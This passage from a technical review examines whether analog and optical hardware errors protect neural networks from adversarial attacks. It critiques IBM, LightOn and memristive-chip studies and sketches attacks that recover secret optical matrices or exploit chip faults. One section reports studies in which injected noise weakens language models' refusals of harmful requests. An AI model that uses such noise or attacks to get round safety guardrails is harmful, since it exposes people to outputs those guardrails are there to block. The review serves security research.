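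An attacker could also avoid the noise by computing the whole attack in software with the estimated weights and using the chip only to test the final image. The attack in the experiment accounted for the chip's fixed errors but used noisy layer inputs, which determine, for example, which ReLUs are active in the backward pass. A software attack would account for the same fixed errors without adding fresh noise. Of the missing tests, this one seems the most likely to change the result, and it needs almost no time on the chip beyond the 2,000 measurements per crossbar.

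In practice, few attackers could make those measurements, because they need the signals at the input of every layer. The researchers' own software could record these signals, but an outsider would have to probe them physically or infer them from side channels such as power use. Lammie and colleagues point out that even OnePixel needs the raw output scores. This is a fair argument that the chip is difficult to attack, but it doesn't show that the network is harder to fool once an attacker has the necessary signals or scores.

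They also argue that attack images made on one chip are specific to it and so are of little use against many chips at once. They did not test this by moving images between two physical chips, and their main experiment is some evidence against it, because images from a simulated chip with different errors were about as successful on the physical chip as on the simulation. An attack tuned to one chip loses some of its effect on another, but a seller of a million identical products should not assume that most of the effect is lost.

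### Drift, harder images and text

The remaining tests were simulations. In one, Lammie and colleagues let the phase-change devices drift. Clean accuracy fell from 87.06% just after programming to 83.71% after a day and 80.87% after a week. The main comparison lists 84.85% for the simulated chip, which is closer to the value after a day. Attack success also tended to fall, and it changed most on the first day.

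This does not necessarily help the chip's owner. Adversarial accuracy is clean accuracy times the share of attacks that fail, so when clean accuracy drops from 87.06% to 80.87%, that share must grow by 7.7% to keep adversarial accuracy the same. If an attack succeeds 60% of the time on a new chip, it must succeed less than 57% of the time after a week for the chip to classify more attacked images correctly than it did when new.

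Another simulation used a larger network and photographs of 10,000 species of plants and animals from iNaturalist. The simulated analog chip was again the most robust target under all three attacks. Its clean accuracy was 57.66%, compared with 60.09% for the original network and 58.27% for the digital accelerator. Because the two kinds of hardware had similar clean accuracy, lost accuracy is less likely to distort this comparison than the one on CIFAR-10. However, the attacker again used the noisy simulation.

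The last simulation tested RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, which is roughly 30 times too large for the chip. The model's task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attack, GBDA, uses gradients to find a probability distribution over replacement words instead of a single altered sentence, and it penalises changes that stray too far from the original meaning. The simulated chip was more robust than the software and digital versions over a range of settings.

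Successful attacks are hard to interpret here because some of the altered sentences no longer have the same correct answer. In one example, Poirot replies "no!" and the second sentence says that he agreed, which is a contradiction. The attack replaces "no" with "mage", which removes the contradiction, but the automatic similarity score is still 0.96 out of 1. A model that changes its answer is arguably correct. Some of the chip's apparent robustness on text could therefore come from failing to respond to real changes in meaning.

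Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to weaken as devices improve. Their simulations support this, since weight noise that reduced accuracy by 1 or 2.5 points gave some robustness, but much less than the complete chip had. The newer flash chip from IBM and Micron is less than half a point less accurate than software on CIFAR-10, so on this evidence its errors would probably add little robustness. The researchers suggest that designers could keep or add suitable noise on purpose, and that digital hardware could do the same. Deliberate noise would be a random defence like those of 2018, and would have to pass the same tests with averaged gradients.

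### Language models on analog hardware

No other group appears to have repeated the experiment on a second chip, and no one appears to have published a test of an optimized attack on a language model running on physical analog hardware. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 show how such noise affects language models, including their refusals of harmful requests.

Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, simulated two small language models with the programming errors of the same 64-core chip. They tested the models on XSTest, a fixed set of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused. For the noisy versions, this is an average over ten random draws of the error, where each draw represents a different chip.

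| Model | Harmful prompts, exact | Harmful prompts, noisy | Harmless prompts, exact | Harmless prompts, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 82.0 | 73.3 | 18.4 | 11.4 |
| Phi-3-mini, hardware-aware training | 81.5 | 80.7 | 16.0 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.0 | 79.1 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, hardware-aware training | 88.5 | 87.5 | 16.4 | 16.7 |

Noise made the ordinary Phi-3-mini answer more prompts, both harmful and harmless. Llama's averages moved the other way, but by less than the typical difference between two draws. For Phi-3-mini, the standard deviation between draws was 6.7 points, so if the results follow a bell curve, about one chip in six would refuse fewer than 67% of harmful prompts. A manufacturer that tested only one chip could easily misjudge the others. Hardware-aware training removed most of these changes and reduced the variation between chips.

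These prompts were not optimized against the model, so the results don't show whether analog errors would disrupt an optimized attack. They do show that noise doesn't inherently make a language model safer. Randomly changing an image classifier's answer often helps when it is under attack, because the attacker has altered the image to make the answer wrong. But when a language model already refuses a harmful request, random changes can only preserve the refusal or break it.

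In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) found a stronger effect of this kind. They added Gaussian noise to the activations in every layer of open-weight models and gave the models harmful instructions they were known to refuse. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers. In most of the models, noise raised the rate of harmful output by up to 27% without any adversarial prompt. Like the output noise that best protected IBM's image classifier, this noise is new on every run and its size does not depend on the input.

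However, Shahani and Scheutz generated the noise in software and chose its level for each model by searching for a range that changed the results but kept the text readable. A real chip might have much less noise, or so much that the model becomes useless. They found no suitable range for Qwen2.5, which went straight from coherent refusals to no answer or nonsense as the noise grew.

Tests of language models on physical analog hardware have so far measured accuracy. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the linear layers' multiplications on a cluster of 16 flash-memory chips and the rest digitally. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 solved 74.8% when run digitally and 51.2% with the chips. LLaDA, a model of similar size that fills in masked text over many rounds instead of writing from left to right, fell only from 70.2%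 to 62.8%.

In simulation, Feng and colleagues also compared keeping one set of weight errors for all the rounds of a diffusion model like LLaDA with drawing a new set for every round. New errors gave no consistent advantage, so the model's tolerance did not come from averaging the noise over rounds. Lammie and colleagues had likewise found that fixed and newly drawn errors reduced an image classifier's accuracy by the same amount on average. Neither experiment measured an attacker's chances against a language model. To do that, someone would have to optimize a prompt on one set of errors and test it on both that set and a new one.

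## LightOn's optical processor as a secret random layer

In the IBM experiment, an attacker could measure a chip's fixed errors and use them. LightOn, a Paris company that makes optical processors, proposed a defence that relies on such measurement being too laborious. It gives the network a layer that computes a fixed, secret function. Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021) put such a layer into an ordinary image classifier in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*. Later that year, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) added it to networks that already resisted attacks in *ROPUST*. Both papers report sizeable gains, but their main attacks either didn't use the secret or replaced it with random numbers. When a simulated attacker knew the secret, accuracy under attack dropped sharply.

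### Light, white paint and a camera

LightOn's optical processing unit (OPU) multiplies a vector by a random matrix that nobody chose. An array of tiny mirrors imprints the input, a string of ones and zeros, on a laser beam. The beam then passes through a scattering material such as white paint, and a camera records the light on the other side. Every camera pixel receives light from every mirror, and each contribution has its own strength and delay. A complex number can describe both, with its length as the strength and its angle, or phase, as the delay. If U is the matrix of these numbers, the light arriving at the camera has the amplitudes Ux. But a camera measures only intensity, so the OPU computes

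y = |Ux|²

separately for each pixel. The entries of U behave like independent draws from a complex Gaussian distribution, and they stay the same from run to run. Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues (2019), in *Don't take it lightly*, put the speed at 20,000 multiplications per second, with up to about a million inputs and a similar number of outputs.

Noise plays little part in the defence. *Total Least Squares Phase Retrieval* (2021) lists two sources of measurement error, the camera's rounding to 8 bits and shot noise. *Photonic Differential Privacy with Direct Feedback Alignment* (2021) calls the random noise "usually negligible", so that project had to simulate the noise it needed to protect private data. Cappelli and colleagues left the camera's rounding out of their simulations because it made little difference. The claimed protection against a white-box attacker therefore comes from the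 attacker not knowing U.

### Recovering the matrix from intensities

Suppose that one camera pixel receives light from two mirrors, with matrix entries 3 and 4i. The camera records intensities, so an attacker who turns on each mirror alone measures 9 and 16. These give the lengths 3 and 4 but not the angle between the two numbers, whereas amplitudes would give the entries themselves. With both mirrors on, the intensity is |3 + 4i|² = 25, which equals 9 + 16, so the two numbers must be at right angles. The attacker still can't tell whether the second is 4i or −4i, or whether both have been rotated by the same angle, but neither change would alter any intensity that the camera records.

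The intensities depend on products of pairs of unknown numbers, so with hundreds of mirrors the attacker has to solve a large system of quadratic equations. The equations would be linear if the attacker could measure amplitudes.

An attacker who chooses the inputs can avoid most of this difficulty by using the first two mirrors as references. Suppose a third mirror gives an intensity of 2 alone, 17 with the first mirror and 26 with the second. Then 17 = 9 + 2 + 6 × (real part), so the real part of the third entry is 1, and 26 = 16 + 2 + 8 × (imaginary part), so the imaginary part is also 1. Each further mirror takes three measurements and two linear equations, and the camera measures all the rows of U at once. About 1,500 inputs would therefore reveal the whole matrix of a noiseless device with 512 mirrors. Real cameras measure weak light poorly, so practical methods turn on many mirrors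 at a time and use more references.

Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues (2019) used such a method on a real OPU in *Fast Optical System Identification by Numerical Interferometry*. It took 6 minutes to solve a problem that took an earlier method 200 minutes. They checked each recovered matrix by using it to reconstruct an image from its measured intensities.

| Inputs | Outputs | Time in minutes | Error of the reconstructed image |
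|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 0.97 | 10.2% |
| 1,024 | 131,072 | 4.01 | 6.2% |
| 4,096 | 65,536 | 6.15 | 21.5% |
| 16,384 | 196,608 | 71.97 | 32.0% |

Cappelli and colleagues argue that recovery is slow and imprecise, citing a case that matches the last row of the table. They say that recovering the matrix with a relative error of 32.0% takes 72 minutes. Halving the error takes four times as long, so an error of 8% would take 19 hours. But in the table, 32.0% is the error of an image, not of the matrix. The matrix in their white-box experiments was also far smaller, with 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. It was about an eighth the size of the matrix in the first row, and running time grows roughly with the number of entries, so recovery should take about seven seconds.

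### Training around the missing gradient

The network's owner doesn't know U either, so they can't train the network by ordinary backpropagation. Cappelli and colleagues put the OPU near the end of a VGG-16 classifier. The convolutional layers turn the image into features, a fully connected layer combines them, and a sign function reduces the results to bits for the OPU. A last fully connected layer turns the camera's measurements into class scores. Ordinary backpropagation can train this last layer, but the layers before the OPU need a gradient that passes through the OPU.

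Direct feedback alignment (DFA) supplies a substitute. In backpropagation, a layer with inputs a_i to its nonlinear function f receives the error signal

δa_i = (W_{i+1}ᵀ δa_{i+1}) ⊙ f′(a_i)

where W_{i+1} holds the weights of the next layer and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. DFA replaces the part in brackets with a random projection of the network's final error:

δa_i = (B_i e) ⊙ f′(a_i)

Here e is the prediction minus the correct answer, and B_i is a random matrix that stays fixed throughout training. If a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct, then e = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). A neuron with the random feedback weights (0.5, −1, 2) receives 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.35, which is calculated without using the weights of the layers above it.

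This works because the forward weights adapt during training until the random signal roughly agrees with the true gradient. DFA trains convolutional layers badly, so Cappelli and colleagues used it only for the fully connected layer just below the OPU, then backpropagated the signal from there to the convolutional layers. VentureBeat's *LightOn researchers explain how they trained an AI model* reports that training with an OPU reached 95.8% accuracy on handwritten digits, an easy task, compared with 97.6% with a graphics card.

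An attacker can use the same method. The image passes through the real OPU, the matrix B projects the error to the layer below, and backpropagation carries it from there to the pixels. PGD then uses the result in place of the gradient.

### The white-box tests

Cappelli and colleagues ran this attack for 50 steps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, using a physical OPU. On attacked images, the network with the OPU was 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary VGG-16, and it was no less accurate on clean images. At the largest budgets, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero, while the OPU network still did better than guessing. This could mean the OPU network is robust, but accuracy that levels off at large budgets is also a sign of a weak attack.

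Cappelli and colleagues also tried an attack using backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For the backward pass, they replaced the sign function with tanh, a smooth curve of similar shape, and the secret matrix with another random one. This attack worked no better than the one based on DFA. They concluded that hiding a layer's parameters gives a network protection that hiding its gradients doesn't.

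But BPDA needs a substitute that behaves like the real layer, and a second random matrix doesn't. With 512 inputs, a gradient computed through an unrelated matrix typically has a cosine of about ±0.04 with the true gradient, so it points in an almost random direction. The test shows that an attacker who knows nothing about U gains nothing by guessing it. A rough estimate of U could make the attack much more effective. The DFA attack has more information, because training has partly aligned the network with B, but it still uses only an approximation that was good enough for training.

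### Attacks by query and transfer

Three further attacks used up to 15,000 queries per image, with a perturbation budget of 8/256. NES estimates the gradient by adding random changes to the image and weighting each change by the loss it produces. The bandits attack does the same but also uses the fact that gradients tend to be similar at neighbouring pixels and from one step to the next. The parsimonious attack treats the choice of pixel changes as a combinatorial search and needs no gradient. Cappelli and colleagues simulated the OPU in these tests for convenience.

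On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered the success rate of the NES attack by about 5 percentage points and that of the bandits attack by about 10. On CIFAR-100, it lowered both by about 1 point. The parsimonious attack was the strongest. It fooled the ordinary network on every image. Without any knowledge of U, it also fooled the simulated defence on 70% of the images the defended network classified correctly in CIFAR-10 and 76% in CIFAR-100. These are drops of 30 and 24 points, but the paper's conclusion gives the improvement as 22.

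Secrecy can't explain the remaining robustness, because these attacks don't use the network's parameters. To find the cause, Cappelli and colleagues took a network trained with DFA and added parts of the OPU layer one at a time. The figures are approximate reductions in attack success on CIFAR-10, in percentage points.

| Added to the network | Bandits | Parsimonious |
|---|---|---|
| Random projection | 5 | Almost none |
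| Reduction to bits | 5 | 20 |
| Both | 20 | 40 |

The effects are larger than in the main test, which used a different layer size. They probably occur because a small change to the image often flips few of the bits, so the scores jump or stay the same, which gives the search less information. Cappelli and colleagues similarly say that the binary layer makes the loss harder to navigate. This is closer to gradient masking than to a lack of adversarial examples, and a digital processor could produce the same effect.

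The transfer test used PGD images computed on an ordinary VGG-16 to attack the network with the physical OPU. On images that both networks had classified correctly, the defended network's accuracy was 15 to 45 percentage points higher than an ordinary target's on CIFAR-10, and 3 to 10 points higher on CIFAR-100. A version with about 80% clean accuracy resisted the attack better than one with 85%.

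Here the whole gain in robustness came from training with DFA. A network trained with DFA but without an OPU was more robust than one with both, and adding the random projection alone made the network more vulnerable. Cappelli and colleagues suggest that networks trained with DFA learn different features from those trained with backpropagation, so attacks on one kind transfer poorly to the other. An attacker who knew this could also train the substitute network with DFA, using new random matrices, but they did not test this.

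### Adding the processor to robust networks

*ROPUST* acknowledges that hidden parameters alone protect less well than adversarial training, so it starts from nine networks in RobustBench, a public benchmark and collection of robust models. Cappelli and colleagues kept each network's convolutional layers unchanged and replaced its classifier with a fully connected layer, an OPU and another fully connected layer. They trained the new classifier with DFA on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, which took as little as ten minutes on one graphics processor.

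RobustBench uses four attacks in sequence, each applied only to the images that have survived so far. The first two, APGD-CE and APGD-T, are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and APGD-T uses a different loss to avoid vanishing gradients. The other two are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and Square Attack. Each network gets one adversarial accuracy for all four attacks combined. This accuracy rose for all nine networks, but Cappelli and colleagues show the amounts only in a bar chart. Clean accuracy stayed about the same or improved, with one exception.

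However, the attacks on the original networks used correct gradients, while those on the OPU versions used BPDA with an unrelated random matrix, as in the first paper. Cappelli and colleagues chose this over a DFA attack because earlier work had found that attacks are weak without "weight transport", which means sending the error back through the same weights that the forward pass uses. But BPDA with a random matrix also lacks weight transport at the OPU, so the same objection applies to it.

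They also computed attacks on each original network and transferred them to its OPU version, which still did better than the original. These attacks had correct gradients for the convolutional layers, which both versions share. But any new classifier moves the decision boundary a little, which may be enough to undo attacks such as FAB that stop just past it. A useful control would be to transfer the attacks to a version with an ordinary replacement classifier, retrained on the same images.

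Cappelli and colleagues did run this control for Square Attack. Retraining an ordinary classifier raised robustness as much as adding the OPU, and no part of the defence made any further difference. They call this result a mystery, but the gain requires neither the optics nor the secret matrix.

For the gradient attacks, they removed parts of the defence from one network in simulation. Leaving out the reduction to bits or the squared magnitude had no effect. Adversarial accuracy dropped a lot when the attacker knew U, and also when backpropagation replaced DFA for training the new layers. They conclude that both secrecy and the training method contribute. The backpropagation comparison is less clean because it also required leaving out the reduction to bits, although this had made no difference by itself. Similarly to the drop with a known U, an attacker who had the right crossbar in the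 Purdue simulations removed most of the gain.

### Attacks with a partly recovered matrix

A real attacker would be somewhere between knowing nothing about U and knowing it exactly. To cover this range, Cappelli and colleagues gave the attacker a mixture of the true matrix and a random matrix R:

U′ = α U ⊙ M + (1 − α) R

M contains ones in the columns that the attacker has partly recovered and zeros elsewhere. α sets the quality of the recovery. In a recovered column, the cosine between U′ and U is α/√(α² + (1 − α)²), which is 0.32 for α = 0.25, 0.71 for α = 0.5 and 0.95 for α = 0.75.

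They used U′ in the backward pass of APGD-CE and plotted adversarial accuracy for each combination of α and the share of recovered columns. The plot shows a sharp transition between failed and successful attacks, and even crude knowledge of U seems to be enough for an attack to succeed. In the region they marked as reachable by Gupta and colleagues' fast recovery method, the attack weakened the defence, but accuracy remained above that of the original network. Their explanation is that recovery methods look for a matrix that reproduces the camera's measurements, which can differ greatly from the true one.

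This explanation is incomplete because different matrices can be equally useful to an attacker. Rotating both entries of the earlier row (3, 4i) by 90 degrees gives (3i, −4). Comparing the real and imaginary parts of the two rows entry by entry gives a correlation of zero. Yet both rows produce the intensity 9x₁² + 16x₂² for every real input, so the derivatives at the input (1, 1) are 18 and 32 in both cases. An attacker who differentiates the whole function |U′x|² gets the right gradient from either row.

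If the recovered matrices in *ROPUST* differed from U mainly by such rotations, their position on the plot understates the attack's strength. A better test would recover a matrix from a physical OPU, differentiate the complete function and report the remaining accuracy. The recovery needn't be perfect, since PGD uses only the signs of the gradient.

### Whether the matrix can serve as a key

A defence can rely on a secret without being weak. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, which says that a system should remain secure when the attacker knows everything about its design. Cryptography follows this principle and still keeps its keys secret. Carlini and colleagues accept such a secret if it is easy to replace and hard to extract through queries.

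The OPU meets the first condition fairly well. Cappelli and colleagues point out that changing the laser's wavelength gives a new random matrix, after which the owner only has to retrain the classifier. They propose doing this regularly so that no attacker has time to recover the matrix. But an attacker with direct access to the device may need very little time. With the settings that Gupta and colleagues used for small images, recovering the matrix of a device with 512 inputs would take about 30,000 measurements, or 1.5 seconds at 20,000 per second, while retraining takes minutes.

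Their other reply is to use a larger matrix. At a million inputs and a million outputs, storing U takes about 8 terabytes, and the device can't process enough calibration signals for anyone to recover it precisely. Such a layer would be much harder to copy but also harder to use, because the layer below the OPU would need 512 million weights to feed a million inputs from 512 features. The largest matrix in either paper's experiments was simulated and had 2,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs.

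An attacker who has stolen the device or taken over the computer that controls it may not need to recover U. The attacker can run an image through the network up to the OPU, flip one of the 512 bits that enter it and see how the class scores change. Repeating this for every bit shows how each one affects the loss. Backpropagation through the known layers, with tanh in place of the sign function, then converts these effects into a gradient for the pixels. Each gradient takes 513 runs of the OPU, so 50 steps of PGD take about 26,000 runs, or 1.3 seconds per image. Cappelli and colleagues stress that the matrix stays secret even if an attacker controls the host computer. That is true until the attacker measures it, but this attack, which neither paper tried, would work without that measurement.

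An attacker who can only submit images has a harder task. If this attacker knows the other weights, software can compute the bits that each image sends to the OPU. The score of class c, apart from the camera's rounding and a constant, is then

s_c = Σ_m w_cm |Σ_i u_mi x_i|²

where w_cm are the weights of the last layer. Multiplying out the squares leaves a sum over pairs of bits, with one fixed coefficient for each product x_i x_j. For 512 bits there are 131,328 coefficients per class, compared with 4.1 million complex entries in U. The attacker could estimate these coefficients by linear regression on recorded scores and differentiate the result. An exact fit would need at least 131,328 images whose bits varied enough, but a rough fit would need fewer. The Purdue simulations showed how effective surrogates trained on a chip's outputs can be.

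This attack requires the raw scores, so an owner could hinder it by returning only the chosen class or limiting queries. Earlier work also learned a scattering medium's matrix from examples. *Turning Optical Complex Media into Universal Reconfigurable Linear Operators by Wavefront Shaping* (2018) estimated the matrix from seven input–output pairs per input element, then refined it by gradient descent, the same kind of method that trains neural networks.

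Keeping the matrix secret helps most against an attacker who has copied the network's weights but lacks the OPU and can't make many queries. The matrix exists only in a piece of scattering material, so it would not leak along with the other files, as a digital key could. An attacker with only those files would have to rely on transfer or on the DFA substitute, and the white-box tests in both papers approximate this situation.

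No outside group appears to have published an attack on either defence or an independent evaluation of one. Cappelli and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is purely empirical and that future attacks could break the defence. Those attacks may come from outside security research, because people who want to see through scattering materials also need to recover the materials' transmission matrices. Drémeau, Liutkus and colleagues (2015) had already recovered such a matrix from intensities alone in *Reference-less measurement of the transmission matrix of a highly scattering material*. Florent Krzakala co-wrote that paper and, later, the first defence paper. In July 2019, Gupta and colleagues still described recovery as impractical at even moderate sizes, but four months later their own method reduced the time needed to minutes.

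## Attacks designed for optical networks and variable devices

LightOn placed an optical layer inside an otherwise digital classifier, hoping to keep attackers out. In *Adversarial attacks on an optical neural network*, Jiao, Song and Xiang (2022) attacked a classifier made entirely of Mach–Zehnder interferometers and fooled it on more than four in five images. Other researchers have designed attacks on memristive chips in which the devices' errors make the attack stronger. These attackers know much more about the hardware than those in most earlier tests, but nearly all the evidence comes from simulation.

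### A linear classifier on an optical mesh

Jiao and colleagues attacked a very simple network with no hidden layers. It multiplies the 784 pixels of an image by a 10 × 784 matrix and picks the class with the highest output. A block of 16 interferometers multiplies four inputs by a 4 × 4 matrix, and the design reuses this block 490 times with new phase settings to cover the whole matrix. After training on 10,000 images, the network correctly classified 91.3% of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 83.5% of small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

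The attacker knows the weights exactly. If k is the correct class and l is the runner-up, the attacker looks for the altered image x̄ that minimizes

Σ_m [ w_km x̄_m − w_lm x̄_m + 2(x̄_m − x_m)² ]

The first term lowers the score of the correct class, the second raises that of the runner-up, and the third keeps the image close to the original x. (The published formula has k and l the other way round, which would strengthen the correct class. The version here follows the paper's description.)

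Jiao and colleagues solved this with 300 steps of gradient descent, but the answer has a simple form. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x̄_m = x_m + (w_lm − w_km)/4

The attack adds a quarter of the difference between two rows of weights, w_k and w_l, to the image. This reduces the correct class's lead over the runner-up by ‖w_k − w_l‖²/4, so the network misclassifies every image whose lead was smaller than that.

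Among images the network had classified correctly, the attack succeeded on 84% of 200 digits and 88% of 200 clothing images. If those images were typical, accuracy would fall from 91.3% to about 15% on digits and from 83.5% to about 10% on clothing. A harder version, which tried to make the network assign each image to each of the nine other classes, succeeded 61.87% of the time on digits and 50% on clothing, with larger changes to the images. Neither version limits how much each pixel can change, so these results are not comparable with those at 8/255.

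The study describes how to build the classifier from interferometers but reports no run on a physical mesh, and the attack includes no optical errors. Mathematically, the target is an ordinary linear classifier. The result shows that adversarial examples carry over to optical classifiers, as one would expect, but the study doesn't test whether optical noise hinders the attacker.

Real meshes have errors besides the heat leakage described earlier. *Bayesian Photonic Accelerators for Energy Efficient and Noise Robust Neural Processing* (Sarantoglou, Bogris and colleagues, 2022) lists fabrication errors, which give every phase a random value before any voltage is applied, and the limited precision of the voltage sources.

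Phase errors of a realistic size change a single interferometer only slightly. One entry of its matrix is sin(φ/2), which is 0.707 at φ = 0.5π. The 2022 photonic chip described at the start had an uncorrected phase spread of 0.015π, and an error of that size changes the entry by about 2%, to 0.724. After correction, the change is about 0.5%. These errors build up as light passes through many interferometers. But in the earlier linear example, even errors of 10% of each weight typically changed the effect of the attack by only 1%, while they moved the clean score fifty times as much. Fixed phase errors would therefore probably ruin Jiao and colleagues' classifier before they stopped this attack.

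### Attacks that look for a chip's faults

Resistive memory (RRAM) has cruder errors than a good optical mesh. Some devices stick at their highest or lowest conductance, and the network tolerates this because it has many other weights. Lv, Li and colleagues (2021), in *VADER*, turned such faults into a weapon. Their attacker knows the network and has measured which of the chip's weights are wrong and by how much. Let g be the gradient of the loss for the exact network and g′ the gradient for the network with the chip's errors. The attacker computes the difference

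g_d = g′ − g

for every pixel. A large value marks a pixel through which the faults have a strong influence on the answer.

The 2023 extension, *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System*, gives the procedure in full:

1. Make an ordinary adversarial image with PGD.
2. Find the pixel with the largest g_d and change it step by step in the direction of g_d.
3. When the loss stops rising, add the next pixel, up to a total of ten.
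4. Stop as soon as the chip misclassifies the image.

The targets were two simulated, adversarially trained networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They largely resisted PGD, but VADER succeeded nearly 100% of the time. A control attack that used g to choose and change the pixels, without knowledge of the chip, did only slightly better than PGD.

This looks like strong evidence that faults help an attacker, but the paper's explanation is incomplete. It assumes that g and g′ are almost identical. Suppose g is 10 at one pixel and 1 at another, and g′ is 10.1 and 1.5. The differences are 0.1 and 0.5, so VADER chooses the second pixel, even though the same small change to the first would raise the chip's loss almost seven times as much. For small changes, g′ is by definition the best guide to fooling the chip, and g is nearly as good. VADER's advantage must therefore come from changes too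 large for the gradients to describe, or from faults that alter the gradients more than the paper assumes. Choosing the pixels by g′ would be an informative control, but the published comparison includes only the version that chooses them by g.

VADER seems to depend on the faults, because when the same network runs without them, its last pooling layer responds to a VADER image much as it does to the unaltered image. The extension also includes an attack called EFI, which changes stored weights instead of pixels. On the CIFAR-10 network with device variation, EFI forced a chosen wrong answer by changing only 20 weights, and overall accuracy dropped by 0.9%. EFI failed on the network without variation.

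The lower robustness that the extension found in networks with device variation may have little to do with the devices. On CIFAR-10, the network with variation had lower adversarial accuracy than the one without (30.90% versus 49.68%) but higher clean accuracy (91.13% versus 85.11%). The two networks were trained differently, and milder adversarial training would produce the same pattern. On MNIST, clean accuracy and robustness both barely differed between the networks.

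### Stuck devices and ordinary variation

VADER stores each weight in a single device, whereas most real chips use at least two. *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator* (Shang et al., 2022) repeats the attack with more realistic circuits. It simulates an adversarially trained MNIST classifier and attacks 500 digits, with 20 random error patterns per setting. As before, the attacker knows every weight and has measured the errors.

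When each weight is stored in two devices, some faults have no effect. For example, a positive weight is stored in one device while the other stays near its minimum, so the weight doesn't change if the second device sticks there. This made the attack slightly less effective, but ordinary variation, in which every device deviates slightly from its intended value, made it considerably more effective. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after the attack, in percent.

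| Hardware error | Original attack | Refined attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck devices, one device per weight | 60.5 | 40.6 |
| Stuck devices, two devices per weight | 64.1 | 48.2 |
| Variation in every device | 46.4 | 38.0 |
| Weights reduced to 3 bits | 67.2 | 56.2 |

The original attack may turn a black pixel white, which leaves visible breaks in the strokes of a digit. The refined attack also tries smaller changes to 20 pixels and keeps the ones that work. The improvement comes partly from having more attempts, but not from a larger disturbance, since both attacks change the image by about the same total amount.

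(The paper is inconsistent about the effect of variation. Its table gives 46.4%, its text gives 49.4%, and its conclusion presents 49.4% as the improvement in attack success. The improvement over stuck devices was 11 to 14 percentage points.)

PGD alone gained little from the errors. The attacker needs to know where they are, and partial knowledge is not enough. On a chip with faults in every layer, the attack was weaker when the attacker had measured only some layers. It was also weaker when the attacker assumed one device per weight but the chip used two.

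The position of the faults mattered more than their number. Faults in the two convolutional layers helped the attacker about as much as faults throughout the network, although those layers hold less than 1% of its weights. An error near the input passes through all the later layers and has more chances to grow.

Shang and colleagues contrast VADER with Bhattacharjee and Panda's claim that crossbar errors make a network robust. Both results can be true because they concern attackers with different information. In the linear example, random errors left the average effect of an uninformed attack unchanged but increased the effect of an informed attack by 17%. *Exploiting device-level non-idealities for adversarial attacks on ReRAM-based neural networks* (McLemore, Sunbury and colleagues, 2023) also treats device errors as something an attacker can exploit.

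### Getting hold of the errors

An attacker must find a chip's faults before exploiting them. Shang and colleagues assume physical access to the device, which is plausible for sensors and other equipment left unguarded outdoors. The attacker can run a standard memory test to find stuck devices, or use the chip's own read circuits to measure every conductance, which takes longer. Heating the chip creates additional faults. If the chip has no faults to begin with, the attacker could heat and then measure only the part that holds the early layers, which Shang and colleagues estimate would be about 100 times faster.

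The owner has few good defences against this. Checking and rewriting every weight takes time and energy, and removing the read port would also prevent legitimate updates. The 2023 extension recommends adversarial training that includes the chip's own errors, and reports, without giving figures, that this resists VADER. But the training would have to be repeated for each chip, and perhaps again as the chip ages, which generic hardware-aware training is meant to avoid.

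Attackers can also tamper with the hardware during manufacture. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden circuit that interferes with an analog accelerator's converters so that its power consumption reveals the stored weights. In a transistor-level simulation that included noise, this attack recovered more than 90% of the weights.

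Their survey covers attacks on brain-inspired hardware, much of it built from the same memristive crossbars. They find that device researchers often report variability, noise or robustness without saying what the attacker knows or can access. Attacks that alter a network's inputs are the most studied software threat, but the tests mostly use software models and a few standard data sets. Only a few studies have checked the effects of such attacks on programmable logic or dedicated chips, so physical experiments are lacking for attacks as well as defences.

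### One image for many chips

VADER's images exploit the faults of one chip, which supports Lammie and colleagues' argument that an attack made on one chip is of little use against others. But an attacker who wants to fool a whole product line can ignore the individual faults and target the trained weights, which the chips share.

Suppose an attacker gradually changes an image in one harmful direction. Each chip adds its own random error to the correct class's lead, so some chips misclassify the image after a smaller change than others. If the attacker stops as soon as one chip misclassifies the image, a second chip will misclassify it only half the time, because either chip is equally likely to be the more resistant one.

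Now suppose that the attacker simulates K chips and stops only when all of them misclassify the image. A chip that the attacker has never seen still gives the right answer only if it is more resistant than all K simulated ones. If the errors come from the same distribution, each of the K + 1 chips is equally likely to be the most resistant, so

P(unseen chip is still correct) = 1/(K + 1)

That is 50% for one simulated chip, 5% for 19 and 1% for 99.

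Fooling many chips at once requires a larger change to the image than fooling the exact network alone. Let s be the standard deviation of the chips' errors in the lead. To fool 99 simulated chips, the attacker has to push the image about 2.5s past the exact network's boundary. If the lead was 5s, the total push is 7.5s instead of 5s, or 50% more. If the lead was only s, the push is three and a half times as large, but about 16% of the chips would misclassify the image without any attack. Making the chips consistent enough to sell therefore also reduces the extra change needed to fool them all at once.

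A real attack searches in many directions and can overfit to the simulated chips, just as the early attack on random resizing overfitted to its 21 fixed versions of each image. The remedy is again expectation over transformation, but with each draw representing a different chip instead of another run on the same one. The attacker can then test the finished image on simulated chips that were not used to make it.

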